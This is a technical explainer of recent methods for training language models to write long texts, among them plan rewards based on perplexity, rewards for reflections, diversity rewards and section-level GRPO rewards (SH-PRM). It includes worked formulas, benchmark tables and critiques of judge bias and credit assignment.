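The reasoning helped all three models. Qwen3-8B scored 71.84 before training. Training on good texts alone added 4.9 points, more than half of the total improvement, and including the reasoning added another 4.0. *COIG-Writer*'s gain may not divide in the same way, but these results make it unlikely that the reasoning produced all of it.

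A model trained with reasoning also writes out reasoning when it answers a new request, so it does more computation and can look back at a plan or draft. These experiments don't separate that benefit from what the model learned in training. In the scratchpad experiments with arithmetic, training on the steps seemed to help only when the models also wrote them out.

Liu and colleagues also tested Wang and colleagues' method. It scored 73.10, only slightly above the untrained model's 71.84 and well below the 76.70 for training on Liu and colleagues' own finished texts. The two methods used different texts, so these scores are weak evidence on whether searching for a plan works better than collecting a judge's comments.

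### Rewarding a plan that predicts the next chapter

A model trained with rewards generates its own reasoning, so researchers need only a way to score it, not written examples of good reasoning. In mathematics, a process reward model can score each step, but a story has no correct next step. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, score a plan by how well it predicts what a novelist wrote next.

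They collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that their models had already read them. For each chapter, the model being trained gets

- a sketch of the whole story
- a summary of the chapters so far
- notes on the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a short synopsis of the next one.

It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the perplexity of the real next chapter $y$, first from the story information $x$ alone and then with the plan $\hat p$ added. The improvement is

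$$I=\left[1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,\hat p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right]\times 100$$

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5 percent. The reward is 0 for an improvement under 0.05 percent, 0.5 from there up to 1 percent, 0.9 from 1 to 2 percent, and 1 for anything higher. The thresholds are low because, before training, the plans made the real chapter slightly less predictable, by an average of 0.06 percent.

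Unlike the model that reconstructs DeepWriter's plans, this one isn't given the chapter it is planning, so it can't earn a reward by copying. It is given the synopsis, which averages 7.4 percent of the chapter's length. The synopsis already contains the author's biggest decisions, so the plan mainly fills in details.

After training, the frozen model wrote chapters from the new plans. People preferred these chapters on almost every measure to those from untrained models and from a model trained to imitate the books directly, especially in science fiction and fantasy. This evidence is valuable because most of the other results on training come from model judges, but the test chapters come from only four books.

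The method assumes that a plan which makes a good chapter more likely will also help a model write a good chapter. The human comparisons support this on average. But a plan for an excellent chapter that the novelist didn't write may receive no reward, and a vague plan that suits almost any chapter can receive a small one. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which builds on this work, uses a reward that also involves another chapter chosen at random, apparently to discourage plans that contain little more than "the chapter is interesting".

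### Rewarding a useful second thought

Liu and colleagues reward the reflections themselves. After training Qwen3-8B on their examples, they continued with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.1 compares each finished text with a good reference text and gives an answer reward $R_a$ of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also picks out every passage of the thinking where the model identifies a problem and proposes a fix. A passage gets +1 if the problem is real, the fix is sound and the finished text carries it out. Otherwise it gets −1. The process reward $R_p$ is the average over all the passages, and the total is

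$$R=\begin{cases}0.25\,R_a+0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a>0\\ R_a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If three out of four reflections are useful, $R_p$ is 0.5, and a text that beats the reference gets a reward of 0.625. If the text loses, the model gets no credit for its reflections, however useful they are.

Under this formula, a text that beats the reference after only useless reflections earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, less than the 0 for a text that loses. A winning text earns more than a losing one only if more than a third of its reflections are useful. This strongly discourages pointless reflections, but it can also discourage good writing that followed mostly useless ones.

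On WritingBench, reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone raised the score from 80.71 to 82.22. Adding the process reward raised it to 83.80 and made the thinking about 20 percent shorter. A separate critic model gave these scores, so the gains didn't come simply from the model learning to satisfy the grader used in training.

The researchers had a model classify the reflections that improved a text. About 20 percent corrected facts or logic, and 10.5 percent made the text fit the request better. The other 70 percent made it clearer, deeper, more complete or more coherent. So most of the benefit came from changes that depend more on the judge's opinion, although the researchers had expected the method to work by fixing faults that a judge can identify.

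### Rewarding variety

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's responses more alike. When asked five times to name a Harry Potter book, a model that Cao and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO chose *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* four times. A model trained with their own method, DPWriter, named five different books.

DPWriter encourages variety at two points. During training, the model writes several versions of each part of its plan, and the software continues with the ones that have the fewest word sequences in common. The reward then looks only at the finished texts. A text earns extra for word sequences that don't appear in the others written for the same request, provided its quality is above a minimum. If $r_q$ is the quality score, $r_d$ the score for unusual word sequences and $\lambda$ the weight given to variety, the reward is

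$$r=(1-\lambda)\,r_q+\lambda\,r_q\,r_d$$

DPWriter produced more varied responses than ordinary GRPO, and most of that gain depended on its variety reward. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's responses are meaningfully different, GRPO scored 7.77 and DPWriter 8.66. Removing the selection of varied plans lowered DPWriter's score only to 8.59, but removing the variety reward lowered it to 7.99. Quality on WritingBench hardly changed, at 6.32 out of 10 for GRPO and 6.43 for DPWriter.

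Varied plans alone therefore did little to make the finished texts different. Geng and colleagues likewise found that asking for a plan didn't make stories more varied. The selection helped more when the reward was also in place and the model had many versions to choose from. Counting word sequences is a crude measure of variety, though, because two stories with the same plot can score well if they use different words.

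### Which part of a long text earned the reward

A single grade for the finished text can be enough to improve a model's writing. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had a model invent writing tasks based on book abstracts, respond to them, write a marking scheme for each task and grade its own responses. They then trained it to prefer its best response to its worst. On the Creative Writing V3 benchmark, the score of one version of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 42.3 to 44.3 and that of another from 59.8 to 62.6. Both gains are less than twice their standard error. Training on reference responses, by contrast, lowered both scores slightly.

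A single grade is less informative about each part of a text as the text gets longer. Suppose a report has four sections that would score 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 out of 5, for a total of 15. If the other reports in its group average 14, GRPO makes every section of this one more likely, including the bad one. If section scores vary independently and by the same amount, each section's quality accounts for 20 percent of the variation in the total for a report with five sections, but each scene's accounts for only 2.5 percent in a story with 40 scenes.

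Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, address this credit assignment problem by grading each section separately. They call the method SH-PRM, for short-horizon process reward method. They trained models to write research reports of three to six sections, not stories. For each training example, the model gets a question, an outline, the title of one section and a reference version of the sections before it. It then writes eight versions of that section. (The paper calls these units paragraphs, but they average about 1,480 tokens.)

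Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 for three qualities:

- **Adherence:** the text keeps to the section's title and the outline.
- **Coherence:** it is logical and follows naturally from the earlier sections.
- **Relevance:** it answers the original question.

The average of the three is the reward $r_{i,k}$ for version $i$ of section $k$. The algorithm then applies GRPO's formula to the eight versions of one section instead of to whole texts, with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ as the mean and standard deviation of their rewards:

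$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the bad section scores 1.5 and the eight versions have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its advantage is about −2. Training then makes that section less likely, no matter how good the rest of the report is. The comparison is fair because all eight versions continue the same earlier text.

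The table gives the scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, which tests long research reports.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight reports, no training | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One reward for the whole report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score for each section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three scores for each section (SH-PRM) | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

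SH-PRM did best with all three models. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the score from 35.85 to 38.84, while a single reward for the whole report added almost nothing. Moving from one grade per report to one grade per section added 0.45 points, and replacing the section grade with three specific scores added another 2.36. For this model, the grading criteria seem to have mattered more than the frequency of grading. For the two smaller models, the two changes contributed about equally.

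In a fairer test with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues kept the three scores but added them up over the whole report before calculating the advantage. That version scored 34.16, about 1.5 points below the 35.61 achieved when each section kept its own reward. On WritingBench, scoring sections and adding up the results raised the score from 63.7 to 68.8, and keeping the rewards separate raised it further to 70.6.

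Using smaller segments improved results only up to a point. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 34.26 with two segments to 36.95 with six, then fell to 33.20 with eight. The researchers suggest that very short segments make it harder to keep the whole document coherent.

### One judge for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the rewards and also scored the finished reports. The untrained model had received no rewards from this judge, and SH-PRM had received more detailed ones than the method trained on a single grade. Any bias in the judge therefore doesn't affect every method quite equally, although Xu and colleagues argue that it does. In one of the paper's examples of improvement, SH-PRM wrote a report with bold labels and bulleted lists where the other method produced solid paragraphs. A judge may score that formatting highly in a report, but it would be a fault in most novels.

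As a check, the researchers had a second judge, Qwen-A30B, score the three versions of Qwen3-8B. It gave 33.95 to the untrained model, 35.01 to the one trained on whole reports and 36.20 to SH-PRM. Gemini ranked them in the same order, but with the second judge, SH-PRM's gain over the untrained model was 2.25 points instead of 6.12, and its lead over whole-report training was 1.19 instead of 2.19. Gemini's insight score rose from 22.73 to 29.56, while the second judge's barely changed (31.47 and 31.46). The two judges may use the scale differently, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable, but much of the improvement in Gemini's scores may be specific to Gemini. The researchers call the check limited, and it didn't cover the 32-billion-parameter model with the best-known result.

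Three human annotators who ranked the three systems' reports on 100 questions also preferred SH-PRM's by a modest margin. They placed its reports above those from whole-report training in 56 percent of comparisons and above the untrained model's in 60 percent.

The paper's main text makes this advantage look larger by giving average ranks of 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.41 for whole-report training and 2.72 for no training. These add up to 6.97, but the average ranks in a complete ranking of three systems must add up to 6. A system's average rank is 1 plus the sum of its loss rates against the other two, so the win rates give ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16.

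### Credit for a set-up

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for keeping the rewards separate. When the reward for a whole document is the sum of the section rewards, the training signal for section $t$ depends on its own reward $r_t$ plus the rewards of all the other sections, which they call interference:

$$R_{-t}=\sum_{k<t}r_k+\sum_{k>t}r_k$$

SH-PRM drops both sums. Dropping the first is harmless because a section can't affect the quality of what came before it. But a section can make later ones better or worse, and those effects are part of its contribution, so dropping the second sum reduces noise but also changes the training objective.

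In the mystery about Vera, suppose a judge gives chapter 2 a score of 4.0 without the trip to the cellar and 3.8 with it, because the scene seems irrelevant at that point. Chapter 20 scores 2.5 without the clue and 4.8 with it, because the solution doesn't make sense unless the reader has seen the clue.

| Version of chapter 2 | Chapter 2 | Chapter 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clue | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
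| With the clue | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

SH-PRM uses only the first column of scores and trains the model to leave the clue out. Crediting each chapter with its own score and the scores of all later chapters would favor including the clue, but it would also bring back much of the noise.

Xu and colleagues reply that the coherence score covers the connections between sections. But the score only measures how well a section fits what came before, so it can reward chapter 20 for using the clue but not chapter 2 for planting it. Their training procedure couldn't measure that later benefit anyway, because the model writes one section and stops. To measure it, the software would have to continue the story from each of the eight versions of chapter 2, which would take much more computation.

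This may be a small loss for a report with four or five sections and an outline written in advance, because the sections are fairly independent and the outline already settles what each one needs to set up for later ones. It would matter much more in fiction, where a scene can exist mainly to set up a later one.

Gurung and Lapata's reward also covers one chapter at a time, but it partly avoids the problem. The novelist has already decided which clues to plant, and the sketch of the whole story can show the model what they are for. If the real chapter 2 includes the light switch, a plan that anticipates it earns credit immediately. Suppose the clue takes up 30 tokens of a 4,000-token chapter, and the plan doubles the probability of each of those tokens without affecting the rest. The chapter's perplexity then falls by about 0.5 percent, enough for a reward of 0.5.
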